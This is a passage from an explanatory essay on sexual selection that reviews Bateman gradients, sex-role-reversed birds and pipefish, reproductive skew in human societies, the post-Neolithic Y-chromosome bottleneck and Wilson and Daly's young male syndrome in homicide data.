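Nearly all of these gradients are correlations from studies that did not experimentally control how many mates each animal had, so the female gradients may partly reflect a male preference for fertile females. Male gradients can be distorted too. A large male might win more females and also supply more sperm to each, in which case some of the offspring attributed to his extra matings would be due to his size. Sanghvi, Henshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing confounded Bateman gradients*, simulated nine plausible situations in which another trait distorts the male gradient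 in this way. A steeper slope in males therefore does not prove that extra mates caused all of the extra offspring.

Genetic parentage tests create a different distortion, because they count only the mates with whom an animal had young. Suppose two females each mate with three males, and one has a single offspring while the other has twelve, fathered by all three males. The test records one mate for the first and three for the second, so extra mates appear to bring extra offspring even though both females had the same number of mates. In Fromonteil and colleagues' data, the average correlation was 0.50 in studies that used genetic parentage and 0.23 in studies that observed matings. The lower figure was still clearly above zero, but it suggests that the overall average of 0.38 is too high.

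Most of the estimates in Janicke and colleagues' meta-analysis also came from genetic parentage. The researchers argue that the distortion affects both sexes and so needn't bias the difference between them. This is reasonable, although the distortion could easily be larger in one sex in any particular species.

Much of this research also comes from a few people. Gowaty is an author of all three critiques of the fly experiment, and Janicke is an author of the redesigned experiment and both meta-analyses. Each side therefore has fewer independent research groups than papers.

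### How large and how general is the difference?

According to *Biological Sex Is Binary and Rooted in Anisogamy*, popular science books still use the faults in Bateman's experiment as key arguments in disputes over sex differences. Those faults are real, but the case for a steeper gradient in males no longer depends on his experiment. The average difference across species is probably real and moderate, though data from a few dozen more species could change the estimate considerably.

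Bateman's principle does not hold in every species. Snyder and Gowaty list studies that found no sex difference in the variance of reproductive success in barn owls, kittiwakes and Bewick's swans. In the California mouse, a monogamous rodent, females varied more than males in number of mates. The meta-analysis covers animals that mate with several partners, so its averages are a poor guide to monogamous species.

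The sex difference can also change with the mating system within a species. *The effects of sexual selection on functional and molecular reproductive divergence* describes seed beetles from lines with weak or strong sexual selection. Females averaged one mating in a lifetime in the weak-selection lines and about two in the strong-selection lines. The researchers estimated the maximum strength of selection for getting mates by multiplying the Bateman gradient by the square root of *Is*. The estimate was higher for males in both kinds of line. Under strong sexual selection it was 1.29 for males and 0.28 for females, and under weak sexual selection it was 0.43 for males and slightly below zero for females.

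The traits that help males get mates can change even faster. *Explaining sex*, which criticises sexual selection theory, cites a five-year study of lark buntings, a prairie songbird. The male traits associated with reproductive success differed from year to year, and selection on a single trait sometimes reversed direction. Strong competition for mates in such a species wouldn't steadily favour any one way of getting them. It would produce a lasting drive for dominance only if dominant males kept getting more mates over many generations.

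## What happens in species where males care for the young?

Trivers's theory predicts that females will compete harder than males for mates in species where fathers do most of the caring. Such species can help show whether males elsewhere compete because they invest less in the young or because they are male. Biologists call species in which females compete harder "sex-role reversed", and Eens and Pinxten (2000) describe them as critical tests of theories about the strength of sexual selection.

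### Birds whose fathers care alone

In jacanas, which are tropical shorebirds, the male incubates the eggs and looks after the chicks. The female, who is larger than the male, fights other females for a territory with room for several males and lays a separate clutch for each. When one female mates with several males, it is called polyandry.

*Brood success of sex-role-reversed pheasant-tailed jacanas* (2024) describes 92 breeding groups, typically with one female and one to four males. Females with more than two males bred for about 76 days, compared with 33 days for females with one male. They also laid their first clutch more than three weeks earlier, so any extra offspring may have come partly from the early start rather than from the extra males.

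Phalaropes are small shorebirds in which the male also incubates alone and the female is larger and more brightly coloured. They don't hold territories, so females compete for the males themselves rather than for land where males will nest. Phalaropes are much less polyandrous than jacanas, and most females have only one mate in a season.

Coucals are relatives of cuckoos that raise their own young. *Androgen-armoured amazons* (Goymann, 2023) compares two species that share a Tanzanian grassland and eat the same prey. White-browed coucals are monogamous. Both parents defend the territory and feed the chicks, and females are only 13% larger than males. Female black coucals are 70% larger than males, sing, defend large territories and mate with up to five males at a time, each of which raises a brood alone. In about twenty years of fieldwork, researchers saw only three female black coucals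 feed nestlings, all at the end of the season when no males were left to start new clutches.

Black coucal chicks hatch helpless, so caring for them is unusually demanding for the father. *Certainty of paternity in two coucal species with divergent sex roles* (2018) describes the species as the only known bird with helpless young in which males always care alone. The males do so even though other males fathered about 14% of the chicks. The figure was higher, at about 19%, in the socially monogamous pheasant coucal. Doubtful paternity alone evidently doesn't determine which parent cares for the young.

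### Bateman gradients in pipefish

Pipefish are long, thin relatives of seahorses whose males carry the embryos, in many species inside a pouch. In *The Bateman gradient and the cause of sexual selection*, Jones, Rosenqvist and colleagues (2000) ran an experiment much like Bateman's on the pipefish *Syngnathus typhle*. They put eight unmated fish in each barrel for three days, then used the embryos' DNA to identify the mothers. They already knew the fathers because each male carried his own young.

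In barrels with at least as many females as males, each additional mate was associated with 24.1 more offspring for a female and 12.1 more for a male. The male figure came almost entirely from six males that did not mate. Males with one mate averaged 52 young and males with four averaged 55, presumably because one female can nearly fill a male's pouch. Females with one mate averaged 24 young, and those with two averaged 60.

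In other barrels, which held six males and two females, the gradient was 14.5 for females and 20.5 for males, not a statistically significant difference. With only about a dozen females, this part of the experiment can't establish that the males' gradient was steeper. But males did all the caring in every barrel, so male care alone can't explain why the females' advantage disappeared.

Jones, Walker and Avise, in *Genetic evidence for extreme polyandry and extraordinary sex-role reversal in a pipefish*, studied wild Gulf pipefish from a small patch of sea grass in Florida. They compared variance in number of mates, rather than Bateman gradients, with figures for four polyandrous shorebirds:

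| Species | Mates per breeding female | Variance among females | Variance among males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf pipefish | 2.27 | 2.03 | 0.17 |
| Spotted sandpiper | 1.70 | 1.06 | 0.17 |
| Bronze-winged jacana | 1.57 | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| Wattled jacana | 1.60 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Red-necked phalarope | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Females vary more than males in every row. But random mating alone would give a variance of about 1, roughly what the sandpiper and jacana studies found, so those figures don't show that some females are better competitors than others. The Gulf pipefish figure is about twice what chance would produce, and the seven females who had mated with males in the sample were longer and heavier than the other 20. All seven also had the highest possible ornamentation score.

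Female Gulf pipefish may compete for mates mostly by being attractive rather than by dominating rivals, since males of other pipefish species prefer large, ornamented females in the laboratory. Jacanas and black coucals are better evidence about dominance because their females drive rivals off.

### Why male care is not enough

In a mathematical model from *The logic of conventional and reversed Bateman gradients* (Lehtonen, Parker and Whittington, 2024), whether male care reverses the gradients depends mainly on how many eggs a male has room for.

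Suppose each female makes 100 eggs, sperm are plentiful and everyone else mates once. If males have room for 500 eggs each, a male gains 100 offspring with each female he mates with, up to five, while a female gains nothing by dividing her eggs among several males. The male gradient is steeper even though males do all the brooding. If males have room for only 25 eggs each, a male's first mate fills the space and further mates add nothing, but a female has 25 offspring with one male, 50 with two and 100 with four. With room for exactly 100 eggs, neither sex benefits from a second mate.

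A father who can look after several clutches at once still has good reason to compete for females. But in species where only males provide care, if females can produce eggs faster than males can raise young, females tend to compete more strongly for mates than males do.

Seahorses are the best-known exception to the simple prediction that males that care for young won't be the main competitors for mates. Males carry the embryos in a closed pouch, which is about as much care as any male fish provides, yet the species studied genetically so far are monogamous, according to *Nocturnal surveys of lined seahorses reveal increased densities and seasonal recruitment patterns* (2023). Larger males may compete for females in the lined seahorse, and photographs published with *When more is not merrier* (2019) show one male seahorse snapping at another across a female they were both courting. But in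 the pot-bellied seahorse, females compete and males choose, according to Bahr and Wilson's *The impact of sex-role reversal* (2011).

*Footprints of Male Pregnancy and Sexual Selection* (2025) concludes that mating patterns, not male pregnancy, predict sex-role reversal in the family of pipefish and seahorses. The pipefish *Nerophis ophidion* has the most basic form of male pregnancy but extremely strong sexual selection on females. Seahorses could fit Trivers's theory if females take about as long to produce a clutch as males take to carry one, since neither sex would then be in short supply. But the prediction would then depend on how long each sex takes, so knowing which parent cares for the young wouldn't be enough to make it.

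### When males outnumber females

The theory also does not explain why males took over the care. One possible cause is the adult sex ratio. When a population has more adult males than females, a male who leaves his brood has little chance of finding another mate, so he may do better by staying, while a female who leaves can easily find another male.

In a comparison of 18 shorebird species, those with more males than females, such as most jacanas, tended to have polyandrous females and caring fathers, while species with a surplus of females, such as the ruff, tended to have polygynous males. The adult sex ratio accounted for about half, or somewhat more, of the variation in mating and care. *Adult Sex Ratio as a Demographic Feedback* (2026) gives the example of Kentish plovers in Turkey, where males greatly outnumbered females and experiments indicated that females could find new mates more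 easily than males could.

A surplus of males can lead females to fight over them because many of those males are busy with young, so females can still outnumber males in the operational sex ratio. Consider a hypothetical group of 18 male and 10 female jacanas. If caring keeps each male busy 80% of the time and egg production keeps each female busy half of the time, an average day has 3.6 available males and five available females. In the pipefish barrels, by contrast, the extra males all started with empty pouches, so adding them immediately made mates easier for females to find.

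*Demographic causes of adult sex ratio variation* (2018) tested the idea using records of 6,119 individuals from six wild shorebird populations. The populations had similar ecologies but very different adult sex ratios, mainly because young males and young females survived at different rates. Where the ratio was unbalanced, most families had only one parent tending the young.

The 2026 study *Demographic causes and social consequences of adult sex ratio variation* covers 261 bird species. Among the species with full data, sex differences in survival and age at maturity explained 38% of the variation in adult sex ratio, while the sex ratio at hatching explained no detectable variation. The researchers also compared several possible causal orders using 67 species. The data fitted best if differences in survival and maturity shift the sex ratio, which in turn affects mating and care. The opposite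 order, in which competing and caring unbalance the ratio by killing one sex faster, fitted less well, though both processes could operate at once.

Gonzalez-Voyer, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Sex roles in birds*, suspect such a loop. They compared over 1,800 species on which sex is larger, which is more colourful, which has several mates and which does more of the caring. These traits were only weakly related, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.29. The correlation between care and size was 0.13, so which parent cares more explains less than 2% of the variation in which sex is larger. In the smaller set of species for which the adult sex ratio was known, it explained about 31% of the variation in which sex is larger and 18% of the variation in mating system, but only 3% of the variation in care.

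Body size is an imperfect guide to competition, however. Female birds of prey are usually larger than males even though their sex roles are not otherwise reversed, and small males can win contests that depend on agility in the air. The weak link between male care and body size is therefore only moderate evidence against the theory. It does suggest that male care matters mainly when it leaves few males available to mate.

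### The dispute over "sex roles"

These weak correlations also bear on the dispute over calling species "sex-role reversed". The term suggests that a whole set of behaviours has switched from one sex to the other, and often it hasn't. For example, *High rates of male courtship in a female-ornamented pipefish* (2023) reports that males court vigorously in a species whose females carry the ornaments. *Multivariate Models of Animal Sex* (2023) argues that polyandry in jacanas is new in evolution and that biologists shouldn't treat it as polygyny with the sexes exchanged. *Polyandry as a mediator of sexual selection before and after mating* (2013) adds that both sexes can have steep Bateman gradients, or neither, so competition doesn't have to be the "role" of only one sex.

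Others find the term useful. *The causes and implications of sex role diversity in shorebird breeding systems* calls it a convenient label. Biologists such as Hanna Kokko and Lukas Schärer have argued that sex differences across the animal kingdom follow clear patterns, regardless of the term used.

Some critics also suspect that human stereotypes have distorted the research. In *Let's talk about sex*, Pollo and Kasumovic surveyed 1,057 people, most of them researchers, about how often male and female animals compete, choose mates, care for young and mate with several partners. People from countries with more gender inequality saw larger sex differences in animals. People who had studied competition among males also saw larger sex differences in competition. Those who had studied competition among females, choosy males or caring fathers saw smaller differences in those behaviours. Respondents'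 age and gender made little difference.

The survey is decent evidence that background affects what biologists expect to find, but much weaker evidence that their findings are wrong. Someone who has studied fighting females may know more about them, and the survey reached over 15,000 email addresses but produced only about 1,100 complete responses. Pollo and Kasumovic's better argument is that researchers often look for a behaviour in one sex and assume it is absent in the other. That could bias a count of species with competitive females. It is less of a problem for the pipefish gradients, because the experiment measured both sexes in the same barrels.

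### Testosterone in competitive females

According to Goymann, males had more testosterone or related hormones than females in every sex-role-reversed bird species that researchers had studied in the wild. The one exception came from captivity, where male and female barred buttonquail had equally low levels. These findings contradict early researchers' suspicion that females in such species would have more testosterone than males.

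Competitive females might still have more testosterone than females of other species. Comparisons across many birds found no such pattern, but they combined measurements from different laboratories, whose results for the same sample often differ widely. Goymann avoided this by measuring both coucal species in one laboratory. Female black coucals averaged about 250 picograms of testosterone per millilitre of blood, roughly twice the 120 in female white-browed coucals. Before breeding, male black coucals had about five times as much as females of their species.

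Two species can differ for many reasons besides their mating systems, so this comparison is suggestive at best. It is also unclear whether the extra testosterone makes the females more competitive. Fights with other females don't raise their testosterone, though Goymann suggests that frequent mating might. The females may instead respond more strongly to the testosterone they have, since female black coucals have more receptors for it than males do in a part of the brain involved in aggression. Female northern jacanas with more testosterone also have longer wing spurs, which are weapons.

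Progesterone also seems to affect aggression in female black coucals. Their progesterone levels fell when researchers simulated an intruder, and females with progesterone implants defended their territories less aggressively. Male black coucals provide all the parental care but had about as much testosterone as male white-browed coucals, which share it with females. In both species, males' testosterone fell while they were feeding nestlings. Females can therefore fight hard for mates without male levels of testosterone in their blood, although testosterone may still contribute to their aggression.

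### What the females are fighting for

Jacanas and black coucals are strong evidence that a readiness to fight for mates doesn't depend on being male, but much weaker evidence that dominance can evolve without competition for mates. Their females fight over land. *Sexually Different Parental Inputs in Pheasant-tailed Jacanas* (2025) found that females with larger territories produced more young through polyandry, so the land appears to benefit them largely by bringing in more males, rather than by providing food or nest sites. An extra male would also increase a female's fitness directly, because he could care for a clutch that she has no time to look after. Her territorial aggression is therefore sexually selected even in the strict sense.

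## How unevenly have men fathered children?

If men evolved a strong drive for rank because winners fathered more children, then some men must regularly have fathered many more than others. Anthropologists' counts of children in living and historical societies suggest that the number of offspring has varied less among men than among the males of most mammals. Genetic studies of how male and female lines survived over thousands of years seem at first to point to a far more unequal past.

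### Counting children in 90 societies

In *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (2023), Ross, Hooper and colleagues assembled records of 80,223 people from 90 societies, including foragers, farmers, herders and rural communities tied to markets. They compared these people with 49 species of wild mammals, 12 of them primates.

Such counts are hard to compare. A 60-year-old man usually has more children than a 25-year-old even if both reproduce at the same rate, and luck produces larger relative differences when people have few children. The opportunity for selection, *I*, mixes both effects in with lasting differences between people. Ross, Jaeggi and colleagues (2020), in *The multinomial index*, therefore devised a measure called *M*:

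- *M* = (N ÷ R²) × the sum of (rᵢ − eᵢ)², minus the value that chance alone would give

N is the number of people and R is the total number of their children. For each person, rᵢ is the number of children they have and eᵢ is the number they would have if everyone reproduced at the same rate. Suppose one man has been an adult for 10 years and has two children, while another has been an adult for 30 years and has six. Both have the expected number, so the sum is zero, but *I* would be 0.25.

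The subtraction removes the unevenness that luck alone would produce, so an *M* of zero means that reproduction was as uneven as chance predicts. When everyone has had the same time to reproduce, the amount subtracted is (N − 1) ÷ R. In the earlier example of ten males with 40 offspring, *I* was 3 because one male had 24 of them. Subtracting 9 ÷ 40, or 0.225, leaves an *M* of about 2.8. The ten females had four offspring each, so their *M* is −0.225, meaning that they shared reproduction more equally than random births would have.

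In 270,000 simulated data sets, sample size and average family size had little effect on *M*. Its main drawback here is that, when researchers allow for age, it understates how unequal men's lifetime totals were if competition killed many of them early. The age-adjusted *M* compares rates of reproduction over the years each person has had, so a man who dies childless at 22 adds only a few childless years. Researchers can calculate *M* for completed lives instead, but that requires records of everyone in a generation, including those who died young.

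### Men compared with other male mammals

On average, reproductive skew was lower among men than among males of other mammals, and the difference in skew between the sexes was smaller. Both were also lower than in other primates. Women's skew was about average for female mammals. Humans are unusual but still within the mammalian range.

Because *M* is very high in some species, Ross and colleagues analysed its square root, keeping any minus sign. The table uses that scale and gives 89% margins of error in brackets. A positive number means the measure was higher in the first group.

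| Comparison | Male skew | Female skew | Male minus female skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygynous human societies against polygynous mammals | −0.59 (−0.87 to −0.32) | 0.20 (−0.05 to 0.43) | −0.80 (−1.03 to −0.53) |
| Human societies with normative polygyny against those with normative monogamy | No clear difference | −0.11 (−0.22 to −0.02) | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.20) |

In societies with normative polygyny, typically more than a fifth of married women share a husband. The sex difference in reproductive skew is larger in these societies than under normative monogamy, but only by about a sixth of the gap between polygynous humans and other polygynous mammals. Women's skew contributes at least as much as men's to the difference between polygynous and monogamous societies. A woman who may marry an already married man can choose a rich one over a poor bachelor, which makes wives' resources more equal.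 Where the rules forbid this, some women have to marry poor men, and women's numbers of surviving children may differ more.

More surprisingly, men's skew hardly changes. Ross and colleagues suggest that in most societies that allow polygyny, either few men practise it or most men eventually have several wives, and neither pattern makes men's lifetime numbers of children very unequal. Among foragers, only about 14% of married men have more than one wife. The three marriage categories are also crude. In the 19 societies with a continuous measure of how many women shared a husband, men's skew did rise with that measure. Polygyny therefore probably does increase men's skew, though 19 societies is a small sample.

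Most of these counts rely on people's own reports of their children. In some polygynous societies, such as the Himba of southern Africa, women openly have partners besides their husbands, so a man with several wives may have fathered fewer children than he reports. Ross and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 29 societies with large samples and careful demographic records, and reached the same broad conclusions.

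Two explanations for men's low skew have some support. One follows Trivers's argument about fathers who provide a lot for their children: a man gains less from another wife when he has to divide his land, cattle and time among all his children. This fits the large gap in skew between polygynous humans and other polygynous mammals. The other is that customs and laws limit polygyny. Skew varies little between foragers, farmers and herders even though wealth is much more unequal in some of these economies than in others, which suggests that something besides wealth limits how many wives men have. But this explanation also predicts lower skew among men under normative monogamy, which Ross and colleagues didn't find.

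Monogamy doesn't guarantee reproductive equality. Among nonhuman mammals, monogamous species have very high skew in both sexes. Many are cooperative breeders, in which a few dominant pairs do most of the breeding and other group members help feed their young.

Reproduction was more unequal among men than among women under every marriage system, including imposed monogamy. So the sex difference that Bateman predicted exists in humans, but it is small compared with that in other mammals.

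### How much do harems matter?

Some scholars have inferred much greater reproductive inequality among humans from certain rulers and elites who kept very large harems. These cases are compatible with low skew in most societies. Suppose a ruler has 500 children in a kingdom of a million men who otherwise average four each. He adds only about 0.015 to *M*. In a chiefdom of 10,000 men, he would add about 1.5, a large increase. A survey of a few hundred villagers would almost certainly miss him in either place.

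The mating account depends on how much an ambitious man could expect to gain. An inherited trait that doubled a man's chance of becoming that king, from one in a million to two in a million, would bring him 0.0005 extra children on average, and an extra 1-in-8,000 risk of dying childless would cancel the benefit. In the chiefdom, the trait would bring a hundred times as many extra children, and it would take an extra risk of 1 in 80 to cancel the benefit. Despots could therefore have influenced the evolution of ambition mainly in small societies, but that is where they had the most trouble establishing themselves. Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018), in *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups*, cite research on how members of small-scale groups form coalitions against men who try to dominate them.

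This calculation leaves out the lesser nobles, who may have had several wives each and were much more numerous than kings. It also counts only the ruler's own children. If his sons inherited his position and his opportunities, his line could keep growing for centuries, and that growth should be visible in DNA.

### Tracing fathers and mothers

A father passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged. Mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes separate from the chromosomes, goes from a mother to all her children, but only her daughters pass it on. Copying errors build up slowly in both. Geneticists can estimate when two men's most recent shared male-line ancestor lived by counting the differences between their Y chromosomes. If only a few men in each generation leave lasting male lines, any two living men will tend to share a recent male-line ancestor.

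Geneticists summarise this unevenness with the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, only luck decides who has more children. A million men could have an effective size of a few thousand if most male lines died out quickly.

Karmin and colleagues (2015), in *A recent bottleneck of Y chromosome diversity coincides with a global change*, studied the Y chromosomes of 456 men from around the world and compared them with mitochondrial DNA from 320 of the men. The female effective population size was more than twice the male size throughout. Between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, the male size fell sharply while the female size did not. The female size was at most 17 times the male size.

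Later papers date this bottleneck differently. Zeng and colleagues place it 5,000 to 7,000 years ago. Guyon, Guez and colleagues (2024), in *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck*, place it 3,000 to 5,000 years ago. The timing also varied by region, with Karmin and colleagues' estimates running from 8,300 years ago in the Near East to 5,000 in Europe and 1,400 in Siberia. All of these dates depend on the assumed mutation rate of the Y chromosome. Another team used a rate about a third faster and dated the bottleneck in Europe and the Near East to between 4,200 and 2,100 years ago.

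Guyon and colleagues estimated from Karmin's graphs that the male effective size fell about 3.5-fold on average, ranging from 2.4-fold in Siberia to 6.7-fold in Europe. The ratio of female to male effective size reached 17 to 1 partly because the female figure was already more than twice the male one and then grew. Zeng and colleagues say the male figure dropped to about a twentieth of its earlier level, which seems too large a drop if Guyon and colleagues read the graphs correctly.

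### Could a few very successful men have caused it?

If the number of men stays constant and sons don't inherit their father's reproductive success, the male effective size is roughly the number of men divided by the variance in their number of surviving sons. Men in such a population average one surviving son each. If luck alone decides who has more, the variance is about 1 and the effective size is about the number of men.

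For a 17-fold drop, the variance has to be 17. That would happen if one man in 18 had 18 surviving sons and the other 17 had none. The mean is still one son and the mean of the squares is 18, so the variance is 18 − 1² = 17. This would have to recur in every generation of the bottleneck, which Zeng and colleagues take to have lasted about 1,500 years, or 60 generations. They consider such a ratio far outside what anthropologists typically find.

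A 3.5-fold drop requires much less skew. Two men in nine would need to have four or five surviving sons each while the other seven had none. Guyon and colleagues simulated something similar, based on the Kipsigis of Kenya, one of the most polygynous societies on record. Some Kipsigis men have up to 12 wives, and about 83% of women share a husband. In the simulation, this much polygyny reduced the male effective population size about fourfold.

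Guyon and colleagues conclude that polygyny alone probably couldn't have caused the bottleneck. The size of the drop doesn't establish this, since a fourfold fall is slightly more than the average they estimated from the real data. A better objection is that people across most of the world would have had to be about as polygynous as the Kipsigis for many centuries. Ancient DNA from burials of the period, mostly in Europe, has turned up few half-siblings, except in one tomb.

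The timing of the bottleneck also suggests that powerful men with many wives were not its main cause. Zeng and colleagues point out that the bottleneck ended at about the time chiefdoms and states emerged, even though differences in wealth and power kept growing. If such men had caused the bottleneck, it should have deepened as those differences grew.

Karmin and colleagues suggested that cultural changes made men's numbers of children more unequal, especially if sons inherited part of their fathers' success. They thought competition between groups of men had probably contributed too. They doubted that natural selection caused the drop in Y-chromosome diversity, because it affected many different male lines. Part of the drop could be a statistical illusion, since uneven sampling from a population divided into separate groups can make a stable population appear to have shrunk.

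### Wars between clans

Zeng and colleagues propose that men were organised into patrilineal clans, whose members trace their descent from a common male ancestor. If there were ten clans of ten men, each clan with its own version of the Y chromosome, a war that killed all the men of one clan would eliminate a version, whereas the same number of deaths spread evenly across the clans would eliminate none. Women married into other clans, and victors often absorbed the women of a defeated clan, so mitochondrial lines survived.

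The researchers simulated populations of 10,000 to 30,000 men for 60 generations. Groups fought one another, small groups suffered more deaths, and the largest group split whenever another died out. After each round of killing, births restored the original number of men. When each group began with its own male lines, many lines soon vanished and one or a few took over, but few or none vanished when the lines were spread evenly among the groups. This held in all 18 combinations of settings.

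Clan warfare could also explain the star-shaped parts of the Y chromosome's family tree. Most lines branch gradually, but during the bottleneck several split into many branches almost at once, as happens when one man's male descendants multiply quickly. The graves of some early herding and farming peoples are also consistent with this explanation. For example, 81% of sampled men from the Bell Beaker culture, from Iberia to Hungary, belonged to a single male lineage.

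The model assumes that clans existed and fought. In the mildest version, war initially kills 15% of a group's men in every generation. Guyon and colleagues object that this rate is among the highest known from any period, and that archaeologists disagree about how violent the modelled period was.

### The same pattern without wars

Guyon and colleagues asked whether clans could produce the bottleneck without violence. They simulated 1,500 people in five villages, each containing three clans. Men stayed in their village and some women moved. A clan split when it grew beyond a certain size, usually 150 people. In some simulations its members divided at random, and in others close male relatives stayed together. Some simulations also let some clans grow faster than others, as high-status clans do in historical records.

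The table shows how much male effective size fell after 100 generations, measured in two ways. The middle column is based on genetic diversity within villages, and the right-hand column uses the same kind of method that Karmin and colleagues applied to real DNA.

| How clans split and competed | Fall based on diversity within villages | Fall estimated as in the real data |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits, with war | 2.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
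| Random splits, unequal growth, no war | 3.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Relatives stay together, with war | 8.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Relatives stay together, unequal growth, no war | 21.1-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Relatives stay together, unequal growth and war | 24.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

When close relatives stay together, each new clan has nearly uniform Y chromosomes, so its extinction removes a whole branch of the family tree. Unequal growth among clans makes extinctions more frequent. These two processes together had more effect than war, and adding war changed the result only slightly.

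The right-hand column is the fairer comparison with the real bottleneck. The peaceful version gives a 2.8-fold fall, reasonably close to the observed average of 3.5 but well below the 6.7 in Europe. It reproduced a female-to-male ratio as high as 17 to 1 only when the population had already been growing for 100 generations before the clans formed. Growth in the number of women may therefore explain much of that ratio.

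The peaceful explanation also has problems. Only about 14% of patrilineal societies have clans that split in this way, yet the bottleneck was nearly worldwide. To get the date right, Guyon and colleagues also had to assume that such clans later disappeared or stopped growing at different rates. CNRS's *Social change may explain decline in genetic diversity of the Y chromosome* (2024) presents the result as calling the warfare theory into question, but in the paper itself Guyon and colleagues accept that the truth may lie between the two explanations. Ancient DNA could help settle the matter, because male effective size falls faster with war. In the simulations, male effective size within villages had fallen 3.3-fold after 20 generations with both war and unequal growth, but only 1.4-fold with unequal growth alone.

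Both explanations depend on clans, in which small advantages can add up over generations. In Guyon and colleagues' main simulations, successful clans grew by an average of 14% per generation, or roughly one extra surviving son for every seven men. An anthropologist who visited for a year might not notice this advantage, but if it lasted for 20 generations, the clan's male line would be nearly 14 times as large.

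### Genghis Khan's descendants

The best-known claim about one man's reproductive success concerns Genghis Khan, who died in 1227. According to Scientific American's *Genghis Khan's Genetic Legacy Has Competition*, researchers reported in 2003 that 8% of men in 16 Asian populations, and 0.5% of men worldwide, had nearly identical Y chromosomes. The lineage seemed to have begun in Mongolia about 1,000 years ago. The researchers named it the star cluster, after the shape of its family tree, and suggested that it came from Genghis Khan's male line. Their worldwide figure is the source of the popular belief that one man in 200 descends from him.

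The evidence has since become much weaker. Hawks, in *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde, and the Y chromosome*, describes a 2018 study of more than 18,000 men that moved the lineage's origin back to about 2,500 years ago. If so, many ordinary Mongols would have carried it before the conquests and spread it along with their rulers.

Askapuli and colleagues (2026), in *Genomes of the Golden Horde Elites*, tested DNA from four people buried in elite tombs in Kazakhstan. The Golden Horde was the north-western part of the Mongol Empire, and Genghis Khan's eldest son, Joshi, founded its dynasty. According to tradition, one of the tombs was Joshi's, but radiocarbon dating showed that the man inside lived after 1300, decades after Joshi died. All three men in the study belonged to the broad group that includes the star cluster, but according to UW–Madison's *DNA analysis provides insight into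 Mongol Empire’s genetics*, their branch is much less common today than the main one.

The men may not have been Genghis Khan's descendants. *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen’s Family* proposes a different lineage for him, based on graves in eastern Mongolia that its researchers attribute to his family. That attribution is uncertain, and nobody has found his own grave, so his Y chromosome remains unknown.

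Even if the original claim were right, we could infer little from it about the size of his harem. In 2003, 0.5% of the world's men was about 16 million. For one man's line to grow that large in 1,000 years, or about 40 generations, he and his male descendants would have needed an average of 1.5 surviving sons each. Even if he had 100 sons himself, later generations would still have needed an average of almost 1.4. Most of the growth must therefore have come from advantages that his descendants kept for centuries. If the line began 2,500 years ago, an average of about 1.2 surviving sons would be enough, even without an unusually fertile founder.

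Other large male lines in Asia probably grew in a similar way. In *Y-chromosome descent clusters and male differential reproductive success*, Balaresque, Poulet and colleagues (2015) found that young, fast-growing lines were especially common among nomadic herders, who often have strong clans. *The medieval Mongolian roots of Y-chromosomal lineages from South Kazakhstan* gives the star cluster's frequency as 77% in the Kerey, a Kazakh clan, and 35% among Mongols.

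### From male lines to mating success

The 17-to-1 ratio compares effective population sizes and does not mean that 17 women had children for every man who did. Zeng and colleagues encourage that misreading by describing effective size as the number of individuals who contribute offspring to the next generation. In their own simulations, diversity collapsed while the number of men in each generation stayed the same, and the collapse did not require polygyny.

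Y chromosomes pass only from father to son, so a man with eight daughters and no sons leaves no Y chromosome, however many grandchildren he has. A man's Y chromosome may also have become common either because he had many wives or because his sons were more likely to survive on his clan's better land, and Y-chromosome data can't distinguish the two. Having many wives would support the mating account of the drive for power, while better survival of sons would fit the broader resource account.

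The rest of the genome could be used to check this, because fathers contribute half of it. If a few men fathered most of the children, diversity there should have fallen too. Karmin and colleagues note that most existing methods were too weak to detect such a brief and recent drop.

The bottleneck also came too late to explain the origin of the desire for rank. The ancestors of people in Europe, Asia and Australia had spread out by about 50,000 years ago, so a desire they all share is probably older than that. Before the bottleneck, the gap between the sexes was much smaller, with a female effective size somewhat more than twice the male one. If unequal reproduction caused all of that gap, men's numbers of surviving sons varied a little over twice as much as women's numbers of surviving daughters. Some of the gap may instead reflect natural selection on the Y chromosome or where couples lived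 after marriage. Ross and colleagues think the Y chromosome evidence and men's larger bodies suggest a history of mild to moderate polygyny.

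## Why are young men the most violent and the readiest to take risks?

If some ancestral men had several wives and others had none, selection may have favoured men who took big risks at the age when most men were finding wives. The psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly looked for signs of this in homicide records. Killing is rare, but police record it more reliably than other violence, and for each killing there are presumably many fights in which nobody died.

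### Killings in Detroit

Wilson and Daly's best-known study, from 1985, covers homicides in Detroit in 1972. As Farsang and Kocsor recount in *The Young Male Syndrome Revisited* (2016), young, unmarried and unemployed men were far more common among both killers and victims than in the city as a whole. Wilson and Daly called this pattern the young male syndrome. They concluded that many of the killings, perhaps most, were contests over status in which neither man would back down.

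An earlier study of Philadelphia classed 37% of homicides as altercations of "relatively trivial origin", such as an insult, a curse or a shove. *Substantial but Misunderstood Human Sexual Dimorphism Results Mainly From Sexual Selection* also reports that trivial incidents are the most common recorded motive for same-sex killings. "Trivial" describes only how the quarrel began. The view that the men were defending their standing is an interpretation, but it is hard to find a better explanation for why they would risk death over an insult.

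The age pattern is similar in places with very different homicide rates. *A Lifespan Perspective on Homicidal Violence* (Wilson and Daly, 1993) compared how often men of different ages killed unrelated men in Canada, Chicago, and England and Wales. The peak rate in Chicago was 30 times that in England and Wales, but the age curves had nearly the same shape. The killers' median ages in the three places were 26, 24 and 25.

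Young men also take more risks when they drive. In the United States in 1970, men died at a higher rate than women per mile driven, and the gap was widest in the late teens and early twenties. But young male drivers underestimate the dangers of the road and overestimate their own skill, so they may take risks because they don't notice them, rather than because they care more about what they could win. Wilson and Daly acknowledged that nobody had worked out which of these explains young men's violence.

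### When a bad bet pays

Suppose a man needs ten cattle to marry, and a married man can expect four children. An unmarried man with six cattle is considering a raid that gives him a 30% chance of coming home with six more and a 70% chance of dying. The raid would reduce his expected herd from six cattle to 3.6, but it would raise his expected number of children from zero to 1.2 (0.3 × 4), because he cannot marry if he stays at home.

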